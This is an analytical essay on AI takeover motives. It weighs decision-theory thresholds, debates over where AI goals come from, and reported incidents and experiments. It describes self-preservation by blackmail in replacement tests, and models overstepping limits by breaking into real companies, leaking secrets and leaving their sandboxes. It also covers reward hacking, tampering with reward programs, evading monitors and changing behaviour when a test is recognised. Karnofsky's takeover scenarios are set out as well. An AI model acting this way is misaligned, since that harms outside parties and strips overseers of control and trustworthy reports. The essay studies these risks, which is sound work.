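The less a system values the future, the less reason it has to attempt a takeover whose benefits arrive years later. Suppose that working brings a system 1 unit of what it wants every year, indefinitely. A successful takeover would bring nothing for five years and then 10 units a year, while a failed one would leave it with nothing. If each year counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the year before, a takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success exceeds $1/(10\gamma^5)$. That threshold is about 10.5% for a patient system with $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 60% for one with $\gamma = 0.7$. With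 $\gamma = 0.6$, it exceeds 100%, so the system would never try. A system that cares only about finishing a school in eight months has even less use for power that arrives in five years, though it might still lie to a fire inspector to finish on time.

A system whose goal has an end has less to gain from seizing control, but Bostrom noticed that it may still have a use for more resources. A system that wants exactly 32 paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made 32 good ones, so it could always use more resources to count and test them again. Suppose that this doubt lowers $C$ to 99.9, with $S$ at 100. If $F$ is 0, the system needs a 99.9% chance of success to justify an attempt. But if failing is only slightly worse than not trying, with $F$ at 99.8, a chance of just over 50% is enough. A modest goal is therefore reassuring only if the system would lose much more from a failed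 attempt than it would gain from a successful one.

The more averse to risk a system is, the better its odds must be before it prefers attempting a takeover to working. Suppose that working gives it 10% of some resource, a successful takeover gives it all of the resource, and a failed one gives it none. If the system values each unit equally, it prefers the attempt when the chance of success is above 10%. If value grows with the square root of the amount, so that each extra unit matters less, the chance must be above about 32%. With the tenth root, it must be above about 79%.

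**Cooperation.** A system that wants something people will readily provide has a high $C$ and little reason to fight them for it. The school-loving system might do very well by cooperating in a country that is short of schools. It would do worse as more schools were built, even if its goal stayed the same.

**Other values.** Thorstad's refusal to rob banks also fits the rule. If a takeover would bring a system 100 in schools but it subtracts 50 for people's loss of control, then $S$ is only 50. With $C=80$, it would never try. With $C=10$, its concern would only raise the threshold from 10% to 20%. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment serious enough to matter. A system might give too little weight to disempowering people, or it might have some other goal that could grow large enough to outweigh that concern. Tarsney adds that an agent might object to the act of seizing power, however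 good the results, in which case nobody could predict with certainty that it would seek power.

The rule also assumes that the system has definite values and acts on them consistently, but either assumption may be false for real systems. A system that misjudged its chances could try to seize control when it had no hope of succeeding, or fail to try when its chances were good.

### Where would such goals come from?

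Assuming random goals is a way to study how an AI system might behave when we don't know what its goals are. Neither Gallow nor Tarsney claims that real systems will have random goals, and Gallow suggests that training a system for a task might well make it want to do that task. This leaves open how far the goals that training produces can depart from those the developers intended.

In small systems, goals can depart from what the designers intended. Some failures come from rewarding the wrong thing. In an example Thorstad cites, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Other failures appear when circumstances change after training. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, but it also came to value the keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the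 chests.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar in superintelligent AI, with far worse results. They repeat Soares's earlier comparison with evolution. Just as nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that people would love ice cream, nobody can predict the mature preferences of an AI, which they call "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Even if it didn't hate anyone, such a system would want something that people don't provide, so its $C$ would be low, and it would eventually be powerful enough to have a high chance of success.

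Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that evolution is a poor comparison. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly, which they think is much closer to how a brain learns. A child who grows up in a culture where everyone regards charging interest as immoral will very probably agree.

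This does seem to weaken the analogy with evolution. But although gradient descent can adjust every connection, it does so only in response to what the system does in training. For instance, training with simulated clients who never cancel a project can't teach a system to accept cancellation. The example about lending money shows that training works well for the cases it covers. It is weaker evidence of how a system would respond to a chance to seize control, which developers can simulate but can't safely offer for real.

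Thorstad argues that broader training makes large departures less likely. A language model trained on text about nearly every subject can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up a cure for cancer. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such a model understands what people mean when they ask it to cure cancer, which makes some of the older stories about machines taking instructions too literally less plausible. It is much weaker evidence about what the model would do if it had the power to act, because understanding a value doesn't guarantee acting on it.

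Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same point about friendly chatbots. Developers trained the chatbots until they said friendly things, so the friendliness reveals little about what causes it. Barnett and colleagues answer that people could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They also object that a theory compatible with both good and bad behavior makes no testable predictions.

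The comparison with the coworker is weaker than it looks, because people know a great deal about other people, and nobody spent months adjusting the coworker's brain to get the cookies. Under the decision rule, a system with bad goals might also behave well while its chances of seizing control were poor. Still, the complaint about testing has some merit. If today's training regularly produced goals that favored a takeover, at least some systems should be impatient or bad at judging their chances, and people should see clumsy takeover attempts.

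Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehavior by existing models, including blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks, as evidence of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviors are rare and distinctly human. Their reply counts against calling the drives alien, but it offers little reassurance that AI systems won't try to seize control. Humans have often seized power, and most people who never tried had no realistic chance of success. If AI systems inherited human motives, Tarsney's point about near-absolute power would still apply to them.

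The two sides also disagree about whether developers could correct bad goals in time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. They think slow progress wouldn't help much, because a system that gains power gradually can still end up strong enough to destroy the people who built it. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between the two kinds of system. They argue that AI systems will pass through a middle range in which people can find and fix problems, and they compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily conquer the world. They add that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through this kind of repeated correction.

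Gradual progress should help a great deal with systems that act on their goals early, since a failed attempt by a weak system would warn developers. It would help much less with a system that waits until its chances are good. Developers would need some way to discover such a system's goals before it acted on them.

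## What do today's working systems show about motives?

AI systems became much better at paid work between late 2025 and late 2026, so it should be possible to see whether signs of a motive to seize control grew too. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

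The best score on the index rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. Agents still fail most of the projects, and the index leaves out work that can't be done remotely, such as roofing. It also grades only the finished product, so an agent wouldn't lose points for taking passwords it didn't need.

Nobody has a similar index for motives. The evidence comes from staged tests, training experiments and a handful of real incidents. In some, a system did harm to finish an assigned task. In others, a system protected itself when people were about to replace it. A system might also pursue control for its own sake. Any of these motives could lead to a takeover, even if the system seized control only to finish a task, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

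### Breaking into real companies to finish an exercise

The best evidence of AI systems doing harm to finish a task comes from accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The exercises required breaking into a fictional company and finding a hidden piece of data. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The seven runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

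In July, Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found three of the incidents. A fourth was in transcripts that this search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One of these systems leaked a password, which the model used to get into a real company's database. Earlier in the run, the model had looked for money to pay for something its plan required. That search is a very small example of instrumental convergence, because money was useful even for a security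 exercise.

Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that the internet around it was a simulation. To find out how it reached this conclusion, Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to be a sign of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly written that the system was real in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

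The researchers also restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript after changing one thing. When they added stronger evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the harmful plan, the share of reruns in which it said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, with or without the added evidence. Anthropic calls this second fault recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when that could hurt somebody.

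Plain statements worked much better than hints. When one added line said the target was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated target instead. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time if the model had just read it, but only 40% if the model had taken three more steps since. People can't rely on an instruction whose effect fades so quickly. Still, a system determined to gain control would have little reason to obey the reminder at all, except to avoid suspicion.

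The other three incidents fit this reading, each in a different way:

- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test environment automatically shut down the target machine, so it looked elsewhere and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name. That may have been luck, because it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. But when the researchers offered it a way to end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four steps of losing the target.
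- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one. It knew the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. In reruns, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, while a notice forbidding access cut the share of runs that touched its systems from about 69% to 23%. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise. The command for doing so was broken. It tried seven more times during the run, and in between it broke into somebody else's machine.

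A system that wanted access for its own sake would not keep trying to quit. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation with other agents. But the company is judging its own products, and it has already had to revise its account once. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have used the models' writing to make such strong claims about what they believed.

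METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has an agreement to investigate all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. This is far more access than its reviewers usually get. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own document, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

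### The same fault elsewhere

The internet access in the incidents above was a mistake, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Deceiving a stranger is a step closer to seeking power over people, but the model did it to solve the exercise, much as the school-building system might lie to a fire inspector to get its doors approved.

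Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got data that required a payment or an access code, and worked around limits on their own tools. The company considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says the cases it has found did very little damage.

*The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, summarizes what METR found during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were meant to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. As far as METR could reconstruct the motive, the agents were trying to learn how the exercise's scoring program worked. So even this large joint effort seems to have been about a test score. But it weakens the reassuring idea that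 thousands of separate systems might be unable to coordinate. METR's evidence is also limited because 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed.

### Training can spread the habit, or reduce it

Two experiments suggest where some of this recklessness comes from. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real Anthropic training environments where the cheats worked.

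The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and fake good behavior, and in one test it tried to sabotage research code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but some of the misbehavior remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the other misbehavior, although it still cheated. Apparently the wider misbehavior came less from the cheating itself than from learning to do something the model treated as forbidden.

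Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company trained on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. The model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations it broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems, tampered with the program that computed its reward and tried to get around monitoring so that it could cheat. In a simplified re-creation of the Hugging Face attack, a model trained this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did.

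This result bears on whether ability and motive are separable, because the researchers deliberately made the attack simple. The test therefore measured willingness more than skill, and training alone had changed the willingness. The model also comes close to having a standing goal, since it pursued high scores from one task to the next. Christiano expected capable systems to end up wanting something like this. A system that wants high scores would benefit from controlling whoever does the scoring, and tampering with its own reward is already a small attempt to gain that kind of control.

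Such environments also occur outside experiments. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks. In February, it had discarded three days of training on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, after the model started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer.

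Training can also discourage a model from persisting. Anthropic builds some environments in which the task is impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. These resemble the canceled building projects that developers could add to a construction system's training. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few such environments and another without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that removing the environments was a mistake and probably made the model behave worse.

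A later comparison supports this. The researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training, when its average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and continued training it on a wider range of these environments. The average fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

The episode gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that passivity is in tension with usefulness, because a company preferred the more headstrong model. But the support is weaker than it looks, because the more usable version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which could explain much of the preference. Anthropic also no longer thinks the environments did much to make the model lazy.

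### Has misbehavior grown with ability?

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions and ran eight of its models through them. One was a security exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Another set of tasks, in ordinary software and data work, tempted the model to get out of its test environment. The table lists the models roughly from older to newer:

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to leave its test environment |
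|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1, the most capable of these models, behaved much better than Mythos 5 and never tried to leave its environment, so misbehavior does not simply rise with ability. But the left-hand column shows no improvement since Opus 4.6, and a model that takes a severely harmful action in a third of runs is not safe.

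The exact numbers should be read with caution because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behavior. They also come from one company that was working hard on the problem, and developers who put less effort into correcting their models might see a different trend. The table therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that greater ability causes misbehavior and that extra training masked the effect.

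### Self-protection under pressure

Anthropic ran the best-known test of self-protection in 2025, under the name *agentic misalignment*. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace it that afternoon. The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its assigned goal, usually to serve American interests, conflicted with the company's new direction.

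With both pressures present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of 100 trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models did so much less often, including GPT-4o at 15% and Qwen3-235B at 9%. With neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone. So something in the situation had to give the models a reason to blackmail, and they were not looking for chances to use people's secrets.

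The researchers then removed the assigned goal and said that the replacement would have the same priorities as the current model. The models reacted very differently:

| Model | Blackmail with an assigned goal and a replacement that opposes it | Blackmail with no assigned goal and a replacement that shares the model's priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
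| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

For GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the conflict over goals explains nearly all of the blackmail. They protected themselves because they needed to keep running to pursue the goals they had been given, as instrumental convergence predicts. That explanation mostly fails for Claude Opus 4, which still resorted to blackmail without the conflict, so its behavior is stronger evidence of self-protection for its own sake. But the models' written reasoning was mixed. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted the executive's claim that the new system had the same priorities, or reasoned that losing a useful assistant would hurt the company.

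Self-protection wasn't necessary for serious misbehavior either. In another scenario, the company guaranteed that the model would stay in place, but a rival that shared its assigned goal asked for secret defense blueprints. All 16 models leaked them, at rates from 4% to 100%. Claude Opus 4 did so under each of eight assigned goals, from 84% of the time when told to promote individual autonomy to 2% when told to put ethical principles first. The content of the goal strongly affected the result, as it did in the decision rule for when a takeover attempt would be worthwhile.

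These percentages don't measure how often models would blackmail people at work. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and removed other options so that blackmail looked like the only way to succeed. The models generally preferred ethical methods when they had them. But a direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate only from 96% to 37%. Businesses can't guarantee that their agents will never face a dilemma, and many would hope that one clear instruction would be enough to prevent blackmail.

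Later models did much better on the same test. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and that it says newer models no longer behave this way. If this is right, the older models were partly acting out a familiar story and hadn't worked out for themselves that they needed to survive. Drexler made a similar point about models that play characters with goals. This would explain why the behavior was fairly easy to train away, but exposing an executive's secrets does the same harm wherever the AI got the idea.

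### Steady goals or scattered mistakes?

A takeover would take many dependent steps, so it matters whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by making random mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same question or task many times, usually at least 30. They split the error into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

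$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose a repair costs $100 and a model estimates the price several times. If every estimate is $110, all of the error is bias. If half of the estimates are $90 and half are $110, their average is right and all of the error is variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

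The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because when Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

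In one family of models, larger versions were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as coherent or less so on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that future AI failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

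The measurements are useful, but they don't fully support the forecast. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as bias and variance both fall. If a model's squared bias falls from 100 to 1 and its variance from 100 to 9, its total error drops by 95%, yet its incoherence rises from 50% to 90%. That model is much better at carrying out a long plan than before.

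The measure also compares separate runs, while a takeover might need only one. Suppose a run scores 1 if the model tries to sabotage its owners and 0 if it doesn't. If the model tries in a share $p$ of runs, the squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so error-incoherence is $1-p$. A model that carried out careful, deliberate sabotage in 5% of runs would count as 95% incoherent. Mythos 5 pursued one harmful plan for most of a run of nearly 1,900 actions, and that persistence doesn't depend on what other copies would have done.

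Long paid projects need consistency too, so agents could hardly have improved so much on the Remote Labor Index without becoming more reliable on long tasks. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance, but a project like building a school can't be done 32 times and averaged. Checking work and correcting mistakes during a project may also reduce variance, and developers have strong commercial reasons to improve both.

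Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that their tasks had clear right answers. They worry that consistent error would come to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing, as it did in the reward hacking experiments. But their general picture fits part of the incident evidence. A model that stops when it has just read a reminder, and often carries on three steps later, looks much more like a hot mess than a patient schemer.

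### Looking for control for its own sake

To show that a system seeks control for its own sake, researchers would have to see it gather power that its task didn't need. It might collect passwords on several unrelated jobs, keep access after a job ended, or do worse at its task to gain more influence. None of the incidents shows this. The models in the security exercises were trying to get the hidden data, and the agents at OpenAI were apparently trying to understand the scoring.

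Not finding such behavior is some evidence against it, but weaker evidence than the size of the search suggests. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and selected those with signs of internet access for further review. Transcripts of a model quietly gathering permissions inside the company's own network might never have reached that stage.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, reports that monitors found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. The monitors found no openly malicious actions or long-running strategic deception. These rates are very low, but a million outputs could still include up to 100 cases where the model got around a restriction, and the monitors may have missed others.

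A few results are harder to classify. A 2026 follow-up to the blackmail experiments on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes models acting on their own motivations against a user's instructions, such as protecting another model, influencing an evaluation or steering a human coworker. Protecting another model doesn't obviously help with any assigned task. The models could be imitating human loyalty, or training could have instilled a value by accident. In either case, they would have a motive that nobody assigned, but it would not amount to a desire to seize control.

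URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) summarizes METR's assessment of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments. An agent can have such a motive without wanting control for its own sake. According to the same summary, 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, and an agent that cheats to succeed already has a motive to avoid supervision.

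### When a model recognizes the test

Most of these findings come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting. Across 500 trials, it classified the scenario as real in 21.4% and as an evaluation in 64.8%. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the trials it classified as real and 6.5% of those it classified as evaluations. If these classifications reflected what guided its behavior, a test that models can easily recognize would greatly understate the danger.

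In simulated security exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after saying that the environment was fake, and they were right. These tests may therefore overstate how often the models would harm real people. But Mythos 5 also justified its actions by saying the environment was fake when it was on the real internet. Many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. A model that behaves recklessly only when it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous if it can mistake the real world for one.

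Better behavior is therefore hard to interpret when models can detect that they are being tested. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the evaluation. According to PulseAugur, METR raised the same concern about evaluation awareness in its review of an earlier company risk report.

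Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle what its motives are, because what it writes can mislead its overseers. During the incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. When the researchers hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic also used tools that try to translate a network's internal activity into words. In 19% of the 234 steps where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tools' output gave some sign that the model registered those surroundings as real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence, because the output is sometimes made up.

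These doubts affect the three kinds of motive differently. The evidence that models will do harm to finish a task is strong, because several harmed real organizations, whether or not they believed the setting was real. Self-protection has appeared mainly in staged dilemmas, and newer models' good results on a famous published test could reflect better values, familiarity with the test or both. The doubts matter most for control as an end in itself. A system that wanted control and expected a better chance later would have the strongest reason to look harmless whenever it suspected a test, so researchers would see a clean result whether the motive was absent or well hidden.

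## How much automation would a takeover need?

In the second imagined country, AI systems hold power while people still do most of the work. Whether anything like this could happen depends on which abilities give a group control over a society and how much of the society's work the group has to do itself.

### Six abilities, only one of them economic

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers", abilities that could give a machine a decisive advantage if it were far better at them than people. Holden Karnofsky summarizes them in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. People already use all six at work:

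| Ability | What a machine might do with it | Who uses it now |
|---|---|---|
| Improving AI | Build a better AI system, which might then have the other five | Machine-learning researchers |
| Strategy | Plan better than people, and avoid attempts that they could detect and stop | Generals, campaign managers |
| Social manipulation | Change what people believe and do | Advertisers, con artists |
| Hacking | Break into software around the world | Security testers |
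| Technology research | Develop superior weapons | Weapons engineers |
| Economic productivity | Make a great deal of money quickly | Traders, company founders |

Only the last of the six abilities is about economic output, and it doesn't require a machine to do every job. A trading firm with a few hundred employees can make billions of dollars a year even if none of them can lay bricks. Some jobs require the other five abilities, but those jobs employ a small share of the workforce. A machine could therefore excel at all six and still be unable to do manual work such as changing the sheets on a hospital bed.

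Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about power-seeking AI, uses a similar condition. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* quotes his description of systems that beat the best humans at "some set of tasks" that bring significant power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. The systems wouldn't have to beat people at everything, but they would have to make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.

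Nobody has tested whether the six abilities would be enough. They are all mental, while a society's defenders have bodies and guns and can cut off the electricity. A machine would need people or robots to act for it, so Bostrom's argument depends heavily on the machine being *far* better than people at persuasion or invention.

### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without any superpowers. He sets aside the question of motive and supposes that AI systems with roughly human abilities all want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate. He thinks they could win because there would be so many of them.

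His estimate relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Using figures adapted from an earlier report by Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes $10^{30}$ operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run copies for a total of

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{million years}$$

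That is enough for about 300 million copies working for a year each, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more cheaply, so their numbers might reach the billions. Karnofsky's assumed running cost is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. At the central cost, the same computing would run only about 32 million copies, which is still a very large army. (He says that using central estimates throughout would strengthen his argument.)

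Each AI copy can do more or less anything a person could do remotely from a computer, so Karnofsky assumes that AI *could* automate nearly all office work. But he doesn't assume that it has done so, or that robots can do physical work, so everybody might still have a job when the takeover attempt began. His argument gives much stronger reason to think a takeover could happen without automated physical labor or the actual use of AI in most jobs than to think it could happen without AI that is able to do desk work.

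Cold Takes argues that because people could try to switch the servers off, the systems would first try to secure places to run that people couldn't easily reach, perhaps with help from humans they had persuaded, threatened or won over with promises. In the meantime they would mostly behave well. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless isolated attacks, then start fighting quite suddenly when they see a chance to win together.

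He also thinks a world that deploys very little human-level AI might be more dangerous in some ways. A single escaped system would find plenty of spare computers and few rivals for them. Keeping people in their jobs would therefore not by itself protect against a takeover.

The weakest part of the argument is Karnofsky's deliberate assumption that the systems coordinate. Hundreds of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did coordinate, but apparently only to understand how a program scored them. Overthrowing a government would require AI systems to agree on far more.

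### Small groups that took over countries

Small groups have taken or held control of societies whose ordinary work they couldn't do. In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and about 168 men captured Atahualpa, the ruler of an Inca Empire of perhaps ten million people. In April 1980, Samuel Doe and sixteen other soldiers killed the president of Liberia and took over a country of nearly two million. Around 1900, about a thousand officials of the Indian Civil Service, nearly all of them British, governed close to 300 million people while others grew the rice and drove the trains.

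But other people did most of the work of conquering and ruling. Thousands of warriors from peoples who resented Inca rule fought beside the Spaniards, and the empire had just been through a civil war. Doe's group could hold Liberia only because the rest of the army accepted its rule. In India, Indian soldiers outnumbered British ones by about two to one, and Indians did most of the policing and clerical work.

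These groups could attract followers in ways that might be difficult for an AI system. They could hand out land and official posts, marry into powerful families or lead men who already trusted them. An AI system could offer money or useful knowledge, but nobody knows whether soldiers would follow it against their own government. It could also use copies of itself instead of followers, as Karnofsky imagines, but the copies might not stay loyal to one another.

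Followers can also refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, several thousand soldiers seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled and its supporters called a general strike. Workers shut down the trains and much of the city's electricity and water, senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991, the Soviet defense minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup that failed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

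Automation could remove this protection. A strike would not have stopped Kapp if machines under his control had run the power stations, the waterworks and the railways. He would have needed to automate only the services that strikers could cut off, and the Soviet plotters would have needed only soldiers who obeyed. So the risk of takeover, including by a human dictator, depends much more on *which* jobs machines do than on how many.

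History is a rough guide because successful conquests are easier to remember than failed ones. Roughly half of the coup attempts since 1950 have failed, even though the people behind them usually knew their country well. Successful conquests and coups show that a group doesn't need to do a society's work to rule it, but not that ruling is easy for a group nobody wants to follow.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

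Cotra's 2026 milestones, introduced in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describe how much machines still depend on human workers. She defined them by what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it, or all the AI, stopped working.

*Adequacy* is the point at which machines can produce something, however slowly, with no people at all. No major sector of the economy has reached it. Even in farming, where crop yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, tractors would grow nothing without farmers. *Parity* is the point at which losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people. *Supremacy* is the point at which output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner can now only make a chess computer play worse.

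Suppose that people and AI together produce 100 units a year in some sector. The stages might look like this:

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 45 |
| Parity | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 3 |

The two losses don't have to add up to 100 because people and machines make each other more productive. Machines can also reach parity without being better at every task. In the third row, removing the people would still cut output by 70%.

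Cotra applies the three stages to two sectors that she expects to set the pace for all the others. AI research is the work of improving AI. AI production covers everything physical that AI depends on, including power plants, chip factories and the equipment inside them. Together they give six milestones:

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequacy** | AI agents could advance AI slowly with no human researchers | AI could barely keep itself running and growing with no people |
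| **Parity** | Research would lose more from losing the AI than from losing the people | Production would lose more from losing the AI than from losing the people |
| **Supremacy** | Human researchers would slow the work down | People would be worse than useless for nearly any measurable physical goal |

Cotra thought that AI research was very close to adequacy, and said she wouldn't be totally shocked if it were already there. That would be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it. She expected parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. By then, AI systems might need far less data to learn a new physical skill, so automating production would mainly require building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places.

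Takeover capability depends on a society's defenses as well as on its machines, so no single point on this scale marks where it begins. At AI production supremacy, though, defenses would hardly matter. Cotra expects that every country would depend entirely on an automated military by then, and that AI systems could trivially take over the world "if they wanted to". Whether they would want to is a question of motive, which can't be answered from the earlier points on the scale.

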